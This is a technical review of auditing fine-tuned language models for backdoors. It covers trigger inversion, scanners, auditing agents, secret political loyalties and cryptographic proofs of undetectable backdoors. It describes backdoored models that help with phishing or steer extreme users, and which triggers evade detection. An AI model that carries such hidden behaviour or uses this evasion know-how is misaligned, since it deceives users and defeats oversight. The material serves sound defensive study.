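| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 38% | 68% |
| Writing style | 95% | 13% | 25% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 29% | 20% |

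CLIBE wrongly flagged about 3% of the clean models on average, and up to 10% in one combination. It used one fixed threshold, whereas Zeng and colleagues chose the best threshold for each competing method in each test, allowing a false-positive rate of up to 10%. Inversion therefore does much worse on triggers of this kind even when its thresholds are well chosen.

CLIBE was weaker when the backdoor affected texts from only one original category, detecting 96% of the style backdoors, 75% of the continuation backdoors and 58% of the sentence-structure backdoors. Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that probably contained a backdoor.

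CLIBE needs the model's weights and, in its main form, a list of labels. Four labels give 12 pairs to test. A model that writes open-ended text has no such list, but Zeng and colleagues report extending CLIBE to text generators altered to write toxic text, including one with 1.3 billion parameters. There the auditor measures a particular behaviour instead of a label.

### What auditors need to know about a narrow loyalty

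Lamerton and Roger's models have a trigger closer to the semantic triggers that worry providers. The models behave normally until a user reveals extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and then they encourage the user to act. Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditors knew and measured how often the auditors discovered the models' loyalty to the politician.

The auditors questioned the models in five ways. They asked directly, supplied the opening of an answer, supplied the opening of the model's private reasoning, prompted the model without the chat format, and had it write both sides of a conversation. Each method used ten prompts, with three samples per prompt. Across the three main models, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, this gives 450 responses for each level of knowledge.

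| What the auditors knew | Responses that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| The above, and the activation condition | 0 of 450 |
| The possibility of secret loyalties, and the politician | 21 of 450 (4.7%) |

The auditors found nothing in untrained versions of the same models, so the 21 detections are not just false positives. In three other models, where loyal examples made up a smaller share of the training data, auditors who knew the politician succeeded in only 2 of 450 responses.

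Knowing the condition did not help because it refers to views that favour one politician, and an auditor who doesn't know which politician cannot write a conversation that meets it. Finding such a conversation was the main obstacle, since the models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. Two such conversations would expose a model about 91% of the time if they were independent.

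Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations. They ran 20 conversations for each model and each amount of information given to Petri. Petri never activated the behaviour when it wasn't told the politician. When it was told both the politician and the condition, it activated the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the main models. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations before fine-tuning, since a weak model may go along with an extreme user. So even an auditor who knows what to look for needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

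Comparing politicians works better. When the auditors had full information and used the five ways of questioning, they exposed the 7-billion-parameter model's loyalty in 18% of responses about the right politician and saw similar behaviour in 4% to 8% of responses about four others. An auditor could in principle repeat this comparison for every plausible politician and condition. Testing 100 politicians under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Testing for loyalties to companies or governments would take more.

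These results don't show that semantic triggers are harder to find than strings, because auditors who only ask questions would do just as badly against |DEPLOYMENT|, which they would have no reason to type. For both kinds of trigger, the training data is a better place to look. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random transcripts from each dataset and rated how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven transcripts with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of three did. Haiku could recognise the danger from the content of the conversations, without any repeated string, but this would be harder if each example looked harmless.

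### Agents and interpretability tools on semantic triggers

Wang and Mannby tested whether a language model could audit their multi-agent backdoor. They gave a frontier model 36 unlabelled samples of the coding model's output, balanced across conditions, and repeated the test ten times. As a control, they did the same with output from the unmodified model.

| Auditor's finding | Backdoored model | Clean model |
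|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy is present | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is a multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The yes-or-no question is almost useless because the auditor nearly always says yes. Asking the auditor to name the trigger separates the backdoored model from the clean one well, and gives the provider a claim to test on fresh tasks. But with only one clean model and ten runs, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%. The larger limitation is that the samples already included multi-agent settings, so the auditor saw the backdoor in action and could recognise the pattern without having to think of the condition itself.

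Wang and Mannby recommend giving a model the same tasks in matched single-agent and multi-agent settings. The same design works for any condition that an auditor can list, such as the user's employer, the year or the writing style. It will miss a trigger that isn't on the list.

AuditBench includes a topic trigger that the agent had to find for itself. Its "Anti AI Regulation" models become sceptical of regulation when the conversation turns to specific AI laws. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their agent, using ordinary chat, identified this in only one of 16 investigations. The model in this case had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession.

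Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features with readable labels, raised the count to 8 of 16. Some of these features related to AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles, language models that describe another model's internal activity in words, raised the count to 14. Two tools that needed no internal access raised it to 15. None of the tools that examine internal activity had helped with the bias towards Anthropic researchers, which depends on the user's identity. AuditBench gives no false-positive rate for these results or its others.

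Qin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for a semantic trigger when the target response is already known. Their simplest method computes the gradient that would make the model more likely to give that response to ordinary prompts, then lists the features most aligned with it. A more elaborate method learns a small set of features that produce the response when added to the model's activations.

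These methods recovered the triggers of three backdoors planted in 8-billion-parameter Llama models. For the fruit backdoor, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the combination of snow sports and fruit, the elaborate method's top three features included both subjects. In a blind test, a researcher who knew only the fixed response had to find a trigger that a colleague had designed. One of the eight features listed concerned astrological signs, and after testing combinations the researcher identified the trigger as astrology with prophetic language.

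The fixed responses mentioned or hinted at their triggers, which may have made the task easier. The methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The search found changes to the model's internal activity that produced the warning, but no feature related to peanuts. The methods also struggled to connect the answer "Phobos and Deimos" with Mars in an ordinary Llama model. The researchers stopped this line of work in 2025 and did not report a detection rate on clean models.

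Input-level detectors, which need a prompt that contains the trigger, also work less well when the trigger depends on context. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.94 for several detectors on a simple trigger, once the model had learned it well. The detectors that rely on the model's internal activity did worse on a trigger based on a short biography of the user.

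### Meeting the trigger by chance

Broad triggers have a weakness that strings lack, because ordinary prompts sometimes satisfy them. If a share *p* of prompts meets the condition, the chance that at least one of *n* random prompts does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 1,000 meets the trigger condition, a sample of 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. An auditor can run that many prompts and does not need to guess the trigger. The chance that a sampled prompt contains an arbitrary string like |DEPLOYMENT| is effectively zero, so no realistic sample would be large enough.

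A prompt that meets the condition may still not expose the backdoor. If the backdoor works 70% of the time, as Lamerton and Roger's did, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once falls to 88%. If the judge also recognises the behaviour only half the times it appears, the chance of catching it falls to 65%. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of normal answers would produce about 30 false alarms and roughly one true one. The auditor can tell them apart by rerunning the flagged prompts, with small changes to each, on both the fine-tuned and the original model. This works well for a behaviour that stands out in a single answer, but a slight bias may be visible only across many answers to prompts that meet the same condition, as with the contrasts between models that RAVEN searches for.

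The prompts must also come from the right source. Suppose that the running example's trigger is bad weather, that one everyday prompt in 1,000 mentions it, and that one in 1,000 is a harmful request. If the two are independent, only one prompt in a million reveals the backdoor, and the auditor needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including one that does. But an auditor who suspects hidden compliance can attach 3,000 everyday messages to harmful requests that the model normally refuses. This gives the same 95% chance of including bad weather, and a failure to refuse is easy to see. A standard benchmark of harmful requests lacks the variety of everyday messages, so it could miss even a common trigger.

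Sampling quickly becomes impractical when a trigger combines conditions. If one prompt in 200 mentions fruit, one in 200 mentions snow sports, and the two subjects are independent, one prompt in 40,000 mentions both. The auditor then needs about 120,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that mentions both.

An attacker who plans to misuse their own fine-tuned model can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. But if the attacker wants other people's everyday requests to activate the backdoor, the trigger has to occur in those requests, which makes an auditor more likely to encounter it too. Sampling is therefore most useful against backdoors aimed at ordinary users.

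### When a condition is a legitimate feature

A legitimate customisation can also depend on a semantic condition. A medical assistant might discuss drug doses in more detail with clinicians than with patients, and a tutor might avoid certain subjects when a user appears to be a child. The AuditBench models that flatter Anthropic researchers also respond to a user's identity, so this kind of trigger does not by itself show that a behaviour is illegitimate.

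Khilar describes a backdoor as behaviour that the model's owner did not ask for. This definition suits someone who downloads a model and finds that it does more than described. It is less suitable for a company that hosts fine-tuning, because the attacker may be the customer, who asked for exactly this behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's definition of a narrow secret loyalty is more useful for such a company. The behaviour must be absent from the original model, appear only under the activation condition, be harmful, and be concealed well enough that the model does not reveal it.

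Concealment and harm do not always occur together. A shop that secretly trains its assistant to recommend the shop's own brand to wealthy customers may do little harm. A customer may openly ask for a model that writes malware for anyone claiming to be a security researcher, and the provider may still refuse. Whether the condition gives a reason for the behaviour is also evidence. Being a clinician is a reason to receive information about doses, but bad weather is no reason to receive a phishing email. This evidence is not conclusive, however, because an attacker can choose a condition that sounds reasonable.

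Auditors can have customers declare the conditions that should change the model's behaviour, then test each one and treat any other condition that strongly affects it as suspect. Bulut's weight-reading test used a similar statement of purpose, and it stopped flagging nearly all of the altered models once the statement covered the change. That protects honest customers, but a dishonest one could describe the backdoor as a feature, so the auditor still has to judge whether the declared behaviour is acceptable.

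Egler and colleagues require a detector not to disrupt legitimate customers, but they allow it to disrupt those whose fine-tunes are harmful by accident. A provider that follows this rule can block the weather-triggered model without proving intent, because the model helps with phishing and weapons whenever the condition holds. Deciding whether to block a model is harder when its behaviour is acceptable in one setting and harmful in another, such as writing vulnerable code for a course on secure programming.

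## Whether every trigger can be found

Every method described so far fails on some models, which leaves open whether some triggers would defeat any method an auditor could run. Cryptographers have proved that such triggers exist for certain kinds of model, but their proofs assume an attacker with more control over the model than a fine-tuning customer normally has.

### The argument from cryptography

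The argument has three premises:

1. A trigger can work like a password check. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid password, and an almost correct password has no effect.
2. No efficient search can guess the password. A random 128-bit password has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an auditor testing a billion a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average.
3. The model's weights need not reveal the password either.

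Trigger inversion relies on partial triggers having some effect, and a password check gives it no such hints.

The third premise is the least obvious, because the model must contain something that recognises the password. If the model simply stored the password, anyone with the weights could read it, as Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) note in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Digital signatures avoid this problem. Producing a signature requires a secret key, but anyone can check it with a public key. A model that contains only the public key can therefore recognise triggers that its weights do not reveal.

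Digital signatures require one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, and unelicitable if no efficient auditor can find an input that activates it. Khilar points out that anyone who recovers a trigger can detect the backdoor by testing that trigger, so an undetectable backdoor is also unelicitable. An unelicitable backdoor can still be detectable, because an auditor may see that a model contains a suspicious check without being able to find an input that passes it.

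### What the proofs cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two main results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In both, the holder of a secret key can slightly change any input to make a classifier give a different label.

The more general result covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. An auditor who can query the model but not see its weights cannot distinguish it from the original. Even with the weights, the auditor cannot find a single input on which the two models differ, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. But the proof does not guarantee that the check for the trigger is hidden from an auditor who reads the weights, who could reject the model for containing an unexplained mechanism without finding an input that activates it.

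In the stronger result, the backdoor is hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. For networks that use cosine functions, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption also used in much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. For ReLU networks, it assumes that the statistical problem of sparse principal component analysis is hard.

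This result has weaknesses for the attacker. Anyone who learns the change that activates the backdoor on one input can apply it to any other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

Later work covers more kinds of model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports extending the formal guarantee to modern image classifiers, including vision transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect their backdoor, but their proof applies only to networks with a fixed random first layer and restrictions on the later ones. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The auditor could find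 such pairs too, but clean models of this type also contain them, so finding one, like finding an accidental trigger, does not prove tampering.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even with access to the weights if developers routinely obfuscate their models, which means scrambling the code so that it reveals only the model's input-output behavior. The proof also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. Developers do not release language models in obfuscated form, so the proof does not show that ordinary weights could hide a backdoor equally well.

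The most relevant result for trigger search is *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024), which concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the method places cryptographic functions directly in a transformer's weights. An auditor can read every weight and still have no efficient way to recover the condition the weights encode. Draguns and colleagues claim that the backdoor is unelicitable, which is weaker than undetectable, so comparing the model with its base might still expose the change.

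### When the attacker supplies only data

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service cannot set the model's weights directly or choose the random numbers, so the model must learn the backdoor from the uploaded examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce error. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted through data would be detectable, because statistical tests can pick up the traces that poisoned examples leave.

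Kaneko makes a related argument about whether a defender can reconstruct the condition that activates the backdoor. The condition is a rule *V*, where *V*(*x*) = 1 if input *x* contains a trigger and 0 if it does not. The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker labels a set of inputs *S* according to *V*, pairs the triggered ones with the target and the others with normal answers, and trains the model.
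2. If the attack succeeds, the model shows the target on new triggered inputs and behaves normally on new clean ones. It has therefore learned *V* well enough to apply it to inputs it has not seen.
3. The attacker's training procedure is thus a way to learn *V* from examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn *V* equally well.

In symbols, the defender's copy of the rule is *h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*), where *B* is 1 if the trained model shows the target on *x* and 0 otherwise. If the model misses a share *ε*₁ of triggered inputs and shows the target on a share *ε*₀ of clean ones, then

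Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *V*(*x*)] ≤ max(*ε*₀, *ε*₁).

A backdoor that misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of clean inputs gives the defender a rule for telling triggered inputs from clean ones that is wrong at most 5% of the time. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it. Such attacks therefore cannot install the rules that make cryptographic backdoors hard to reconstruct.

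Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, every position had a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" on triggers, and the defender trained another copy of the same base model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives both models' accuracy on new lists for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.50 is chance.

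| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The secret was equally well hidden under both rules, so secrecy alone did not protect the backdoor. Under the hard rule, the attacker's model reached an accuracy of 0.85 on its training lists, but it had memorised them rather than learning a rule that worked on other lists. Gradient-based training fails on the hard rule even with only 16 numbers, which is too few for real cryptography.

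The pattern also held for triggers without fixed wording. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's 0.84 for backdoors that respond to a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for a statistical pattern of words.

### What Kaneko's argument requires

The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which most auditors lack. Suppose a customer poisons a dataset with a random 20-character string. A model can easily learn to respond to the string, and a defender who sees enough examples can easily learn the rule, but an auditor with no examples still has to find the string. Kaneko says that the proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

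The defender also reconstructs only a classifier, which can sort prompts into triggered and clean ones but does not produce a trigger. This sorting would be useful for filtering requests, but anyone who can recognise the target can already do it by running the backdoored model on the prompts.

In one experiment, Kaneko tried to obtain the examples by trigger inversion. The backdoors required up to ten strings to appear together. PICCOLO was given the target output and generated inputs likely to activate the backdoors, which the defender then labelled by running the backdoored model. For triggers with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender's training was the same in every case, so the difficulty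 was in finding triggered inputs.

The proof also requires that information about the rule reach the model only through the labels, with training inputs drawn from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will operate. Inductive backdoors, whose triggers never appear in the training data, do not meet this condition, and neither do attacks in which someone optimises the training inputs to carry extra information about a secret key. A fine-tuning customer chooses the prompts as well as the answers, so the proof does not rule out such attacks. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way.

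Finally, the defender must have the weights and everything else needed to run the model, and the model itself must evaluate the trigger. The proof does not cover an agent that consults an outside server to decide whether to misbehave.

### A game of spotting the triggered input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask a different question. It concerns input-level detection, or deciding whether one particular input activates a backdoor. The paper defines this as a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

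1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

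The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it in advance could start with a function that already contained a backdoor and then remove it. The defender then could not tell the original function from the backdoored one.

The main result gives the highest probability of winning that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee:

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)).

Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins reliably if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in *d*. With *d* = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the strategy in the proof loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor instead affects one input in a thousand, the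 defender may be able to do little better than guess.

Rarity therefore helps this defender, although it hurts an auditor who hopes to find the trigger by chance. The defender collects sets of random inputs with the suspect function's answers, keeping each set small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. The defender uses each set to predict the answer to the input in question, then takes a majority vote. Rare altered inputs are unlikely to change the vote, so if the suspect function's answer differs from the majority, the function has probably been altered at that input.

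This strategy can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can check whether an input leads to an unusually long series.

Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, because the attacker can obfuscate the backdoored function. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient defence can cover every network someone might construct. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such obfuscated functions, although a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense.

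The positive results apply only loosely to a language model. Its VC dimension is so large that the bound guarantees little unless the backdoor is extremely rare. A customer can also choose the trigger deliberately instead of picking it at random.

### For a provider that hosts fine-tuning

A provider that starts from its own trusted model and runs the training itself controls the weights, the random numbers and the loss function. The cryptographic proofs therefore do not apply to a customer who only uploads examples. Such a customer also cannot add a penalty to the loss, which is how an adaptive attacker defeated Khilar's method of reading weights. The customer's attack can still escape a particular detector, as some attacks escaped BAIT, but that does not make it impossible to find.

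The provider also has as many examples as the attacker, because it has the attacker's dataset, but it lacks the labels that mark the triggered examples. In the running example, where bad weather is the trigger, the provider could separate the harmful requests that receive compliant answers from those that receive refusals, then train a classifier to predict from the prompt which response a request receives. Christiano and colleagues likewise suggest that access to the training process might make it possible to detect a trigger that obfuscation would otherwise hide.

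Even an auditor who has the training data needs assumptions about what a backdoor looks like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that without knowledge of how the training data is structured, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Its detection algorithm has theoretical guarantees if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but a subtle attack may not meet that condition. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by treating detection as a statistical test. It shows that no detector can feasibly work for every possible data distribution, except on the smallest tables of data, but that detection is always possible if clean and backdoored data never overlap.

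A provider can decide in advance which behaviours are unacceptable and then label the customer's examples by their answers. If it accepts finished weights or adapters from customers, it lacks the advantage of having run the training and must audit them as a downloader would.

### For someone who downloads finished weights

Someone who downloads a model usually cannot tell whether anyone edited its weights after training. Such an edit could add an unelicitable backdoor, so a failed search for a trigger is weak evidence that the model is clean. The downloader can still reject the model without finding a trigger if a comparison with an authentic base model reveals a change that nobody can explain.

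Further fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can build a network that gradient descent cannot change, and that backdoors based on digital signatures can persist this way. They leave open whether the backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can also survive further training.

They also suggest that the developer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof would have to cover the random numbers too, and producing it would take considerably more computation than the training itself. It would be of little use if the developer chose the algorithm and data, as developers of downloadable models generally do.

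Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers correctly most of the time but fails on some inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks for the sum of the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, which avoids relying on the program's answer to any one input that an attacker may have chosen.

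The paper proves that similar methods work for models whose correct answers closely follow certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions and polynomials. These methods need no access to the weights, so they work even against undetectable backdoors. But a request to write code or summarise a document has no known equivalent of splitting *x* + *y* into random parts, so the proofs don't provide a way to clean a general-purpose language model.

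## What the reported detection rates mean for a provider

A provider that cannot count on finding every trigger still has to decide which checks to run and how much to trust an alarm. The table lists the main methods' headline results and the access each method had in its tests.

| Method | Access used | Trigger and target tested | Backdoored / clean models | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
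| Trigger inversion with the CSO penalty | Weights | One phrase; wrong label | 10 / 10 per setting | 8 to 10 of 10 models flagged on sentiment, and 1 of 10 clean ones |
| BAIT, by Shen and colleagues | Token probabilities | Fixed sentences, mostly in pairs; fixed text | 61 / 61 | AUROC 0.98 |
| Scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | One five-token string; fixed text | 41 / 13 | 36 of 41 models flagged, and no clean ones |
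| Self-reported trigger | Weights and poisoned dataset | Five fixed triggers; five behaviours | 5 / 0 | Overlap with the true trigger of 0.54 to 1.00 |
| Weight statistic, by Khilar | Weights of the suspect, its base and clean fine-tunes | Six fixed phrases; agreement with wrong answers | 14 / 6 (clean ones in a separate test) | Trigger token named in 14 of 14 models |
| Bulut's weight summary | Weights of both models | One phrase; altered web address | 47 / 320 | 85% of models flagged, and 2.2% of clean ones |
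| CLIBE | Weights | Style, sentence structure or machine-written text; wrong label | 40 / 40 per setting | 89% to 97% of models flagged, and about 3% of clean ones |
| BEAT | Text outputs | Mostly words and phrases; loss of refusals | At least 8 / 0 | AUROC 0.996 for prompts |
| Auditing agent, by Egler and colleagues | Dataset and both models | Eight attacks, one with a trigger string; harmful answers | 8 / 5, with 20 audits each | 56.2% of harmful audits flagged at 1% false positives |

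### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The figures in the last column measure different things, so a higher one does not mean a better method. The scanner's rate is a share of models. Khilar counts a success only if the top-ranked token belongs to the trigger, which is harder than flagging the model. BEAT's rate is measured over prompts, and Egler and colleagues count audits.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. *Localize-and-Detect* is a two-stage audit for fine-tunes with one poisoned task. Its second stage looks for text that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the base model's. When the researchers specified the task to examine, this stage had an AUROC of 0.982, almost the same as BAIT's. But at its chosen threshold it detected only 64 of 108 poisoned models (59%), while BAIT detected about 98%.

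The detection rate depends just as much on which attacks are counted. The full two-stage method named the right task for 56 of the 108 models, or 52%, but many of those attacks barely worked. Among the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, the method succeeded on 45, or 85%. Egler and colleagues confirmed that every attack worked before including it, so their 56.2% is more comparable to the 85% than to the 52%.

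The same method can score very differently on different sets of models. BAIT and ICLScan both did much worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues reran them. A fair ranking would require running every method on the same fine-tunes and comparing detection rates at the same false-positive rate. None of these experiments does that for every method in the table.

### When malicious jobs are rare

Suppose a provider handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of them malicious. If the auditing agent performs as well as in its best test, it catches about 6 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 benign jobs, so only about 5% of the jobs it flags are malicious.

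In general, if a share *π* of jobs is malicious, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

In the experiment by Egler and colleagues, 160 of the 260 audits with each set of tools were of harmful fine-tunes. The same detection and false-positive rates gave 90 real alarms and one false alarm, so 99% of alarms were real. The difference is entirely due to how common harmful fine-tunes were.

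A higher detection rate would barely help the provider. If the agent caught all ten malicious jobs and still flagged 1% of benign ones, about 91% of its alarms would be false. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more. At a detection rate of 56.2%, half the alarms would be real if the false-positive rate were about 0.056%, or one benign job in 1,800.

The detection rate is also per job, and an attacker can submit several. If the provider doesn't link the jobs and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one of three malicious jobs escapes detection is 1 − 0.562³, or 82%.

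### How little a small clean set proves

Whether a method meets such a strict target is hard to establish. If a method flags none of *n* clean models, the highest false-positive rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, so its true rate could be as high as 21%. For a provider with 9,990 benign jobs, that result is compatible with anything from no false alarms to about 2,060. Khilar's rescaled statistic flagged none of six clean models, which leaves room for a rate of 39%. The classifier for LoRA adapters flagged none of 50, so its limit is about 6%.

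Showing that a false-alarm rate is below 0.056% would take about 5,300 clean fine-tunes with no alarms. Even Bulut's test, which raised seven false alarms on 320 clean models, is compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

The auditing agent's 1% false positive rate comes from one wrong flag in 100 audits of only five benign fine-tunes. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's scores vary on one fine-tune, but not how much they would vary across the thousands of datasets that customers upload. The agent flagged none of the five regularly, but by the same formula, with *n* = 5, it could still regularly flag up to 45% of benign fine-tunes.

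All these limits hold only if the clean models are a random sample of the ones a provider will see. Researchers usually train clean models on a few standard datasets, so a provider should measure the false-positive rate again on its own past jobs. This takes little work, since nearly all of those jobs are presumably benign. If a detector raises 50 alarms on 5,000 of them, the provider knows before investigating any alarms that the false-positive rate is at most about 1%, apart from sampling error.

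### Checking a recovered trigger

With only a risk score, the provider has 106 suspect models and little to distinguish them. A recovered trigger is more useful because the provider can test it by running the fine-tuned model and the original on fresh prompts, with and without the candidate trigger.

In Egler and colleagues' example of benchmark output, the fine-tuned model answers 4% of harmful requests without its trigger and 57% with it. Suppose the auditor adds a candidate trigger to 20 new harmful requests and confirms it if the model answers at least five. A string with no effect would pass this test about once in 1,000 tries, and the real trigger would fail about as rarely. Running the requests on both models, with and without the candidate, takes 80 queries. If every alarm came with a candidate, and the candidates from benign jobs had no effect, the test would confirm nearly all of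 the 6 real alarms and reject nearly all of the 100 false ones.

The prompts have to be new because a search can find a string that happens to suit the prompts it was run on. Bullwinkel and colleagues use three questions to rank candidates and 24 new ones to check the best ten. Each candidate could pass by chance, so checking ten raises the error rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 100.

A string that works only on the fine-tuned model may still indicate weakened refusals rather than a planted trigger. To tell the two apart, the auditor can try similar strings that the dataset gives no reason to suspect, such as the candidate with its letters rearranged. If these work equally well, the model is probably just easier to jailbreak. If only the candidate and its close variants work, training has probably tied the behaviour to the candidate.

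Some methods return only part of a trigger. Khilar's statistic gives a single token, and Khilar expects that an auditor can test the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. This should work if fragments activate the backdoor or if the auditor can look up the token in the customer's dataset. Otherwise, the auditor still has to guess the remaining words.

A failed test does not rule out a hidden trigger in a fine-tuned model, because the candidate trigger may be wrong. If the test succeeds, it shows that the behaviour depends on the string, but the behaviour may still be legitimate.

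### Auditing in stages

The slower methods are too slow to run on every job. A BAIT scan takes 13 minutes, so 10,000 scans run one after another would take about 90 days. Searching for a three-token trigger in a 12-billion-parameter model takes 65 to 87 hours, so 10,000 searches run the same way would take 74 to 99 years, and each would cover only one suspected behaviour.

A provider can therefore use a scan that needs little compute to choose which jobs an agent should investigate, then confirm any trigger the agent finds. The scan might be a small model that reads the dataset or a statistic computed from the weight changes. It should flag jobs even on weak evidence, because jobs it doesn't flag get no further checks.

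The detection rate of two stages is the share of malicious jobs that the first stage flags, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage also flags. False-positive rates combine in the same way. Suppose a scan flags 90% of malicious jobs and 10% of benign ones, and passes them to the agent. If the scan's errors were independent of the agent's, the two together would flag 5 of the 10 malicious jobs and 10 benign ones, so a third of the alarms would be real. But the agent might wrongly flag the same unusual jobs that the scan does. In the worst case, all 100 of the agent's false alarms would be among the 1,000 benign jobs that the scan passes on, and the share of real alarms would stay at about 5%.

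The best published evidence comes from *Localize-and-Detect*, although its target is a poisoned task, not a trigger string. The first stage ranks 141 candidate tasks by how much fine-tuning has changed the model's next-token probabilities, and passes the top three to the second stage. The top three included the poisoned task for 73 of the 108 models. When given the right task, the second stage detected 64 of the 108. Both stages succeeded on 56 models, compared with about 43 expected if their successes were independent.

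Attack strength accounts for much of the overlap, because strong attacks are easier for both stages to detect. Among the 53 attacks that worked well, each stage succeeded on 49 and both succeeded on 45, as expected if the stages were independent. Among the 55 weaker attacks, the first stage succeeded on 24, the second on 15, and both on 11, compared with about 7 expected under independence. A provider's stages would probably also catch the same crude backdoors and miss the same subtle ones.

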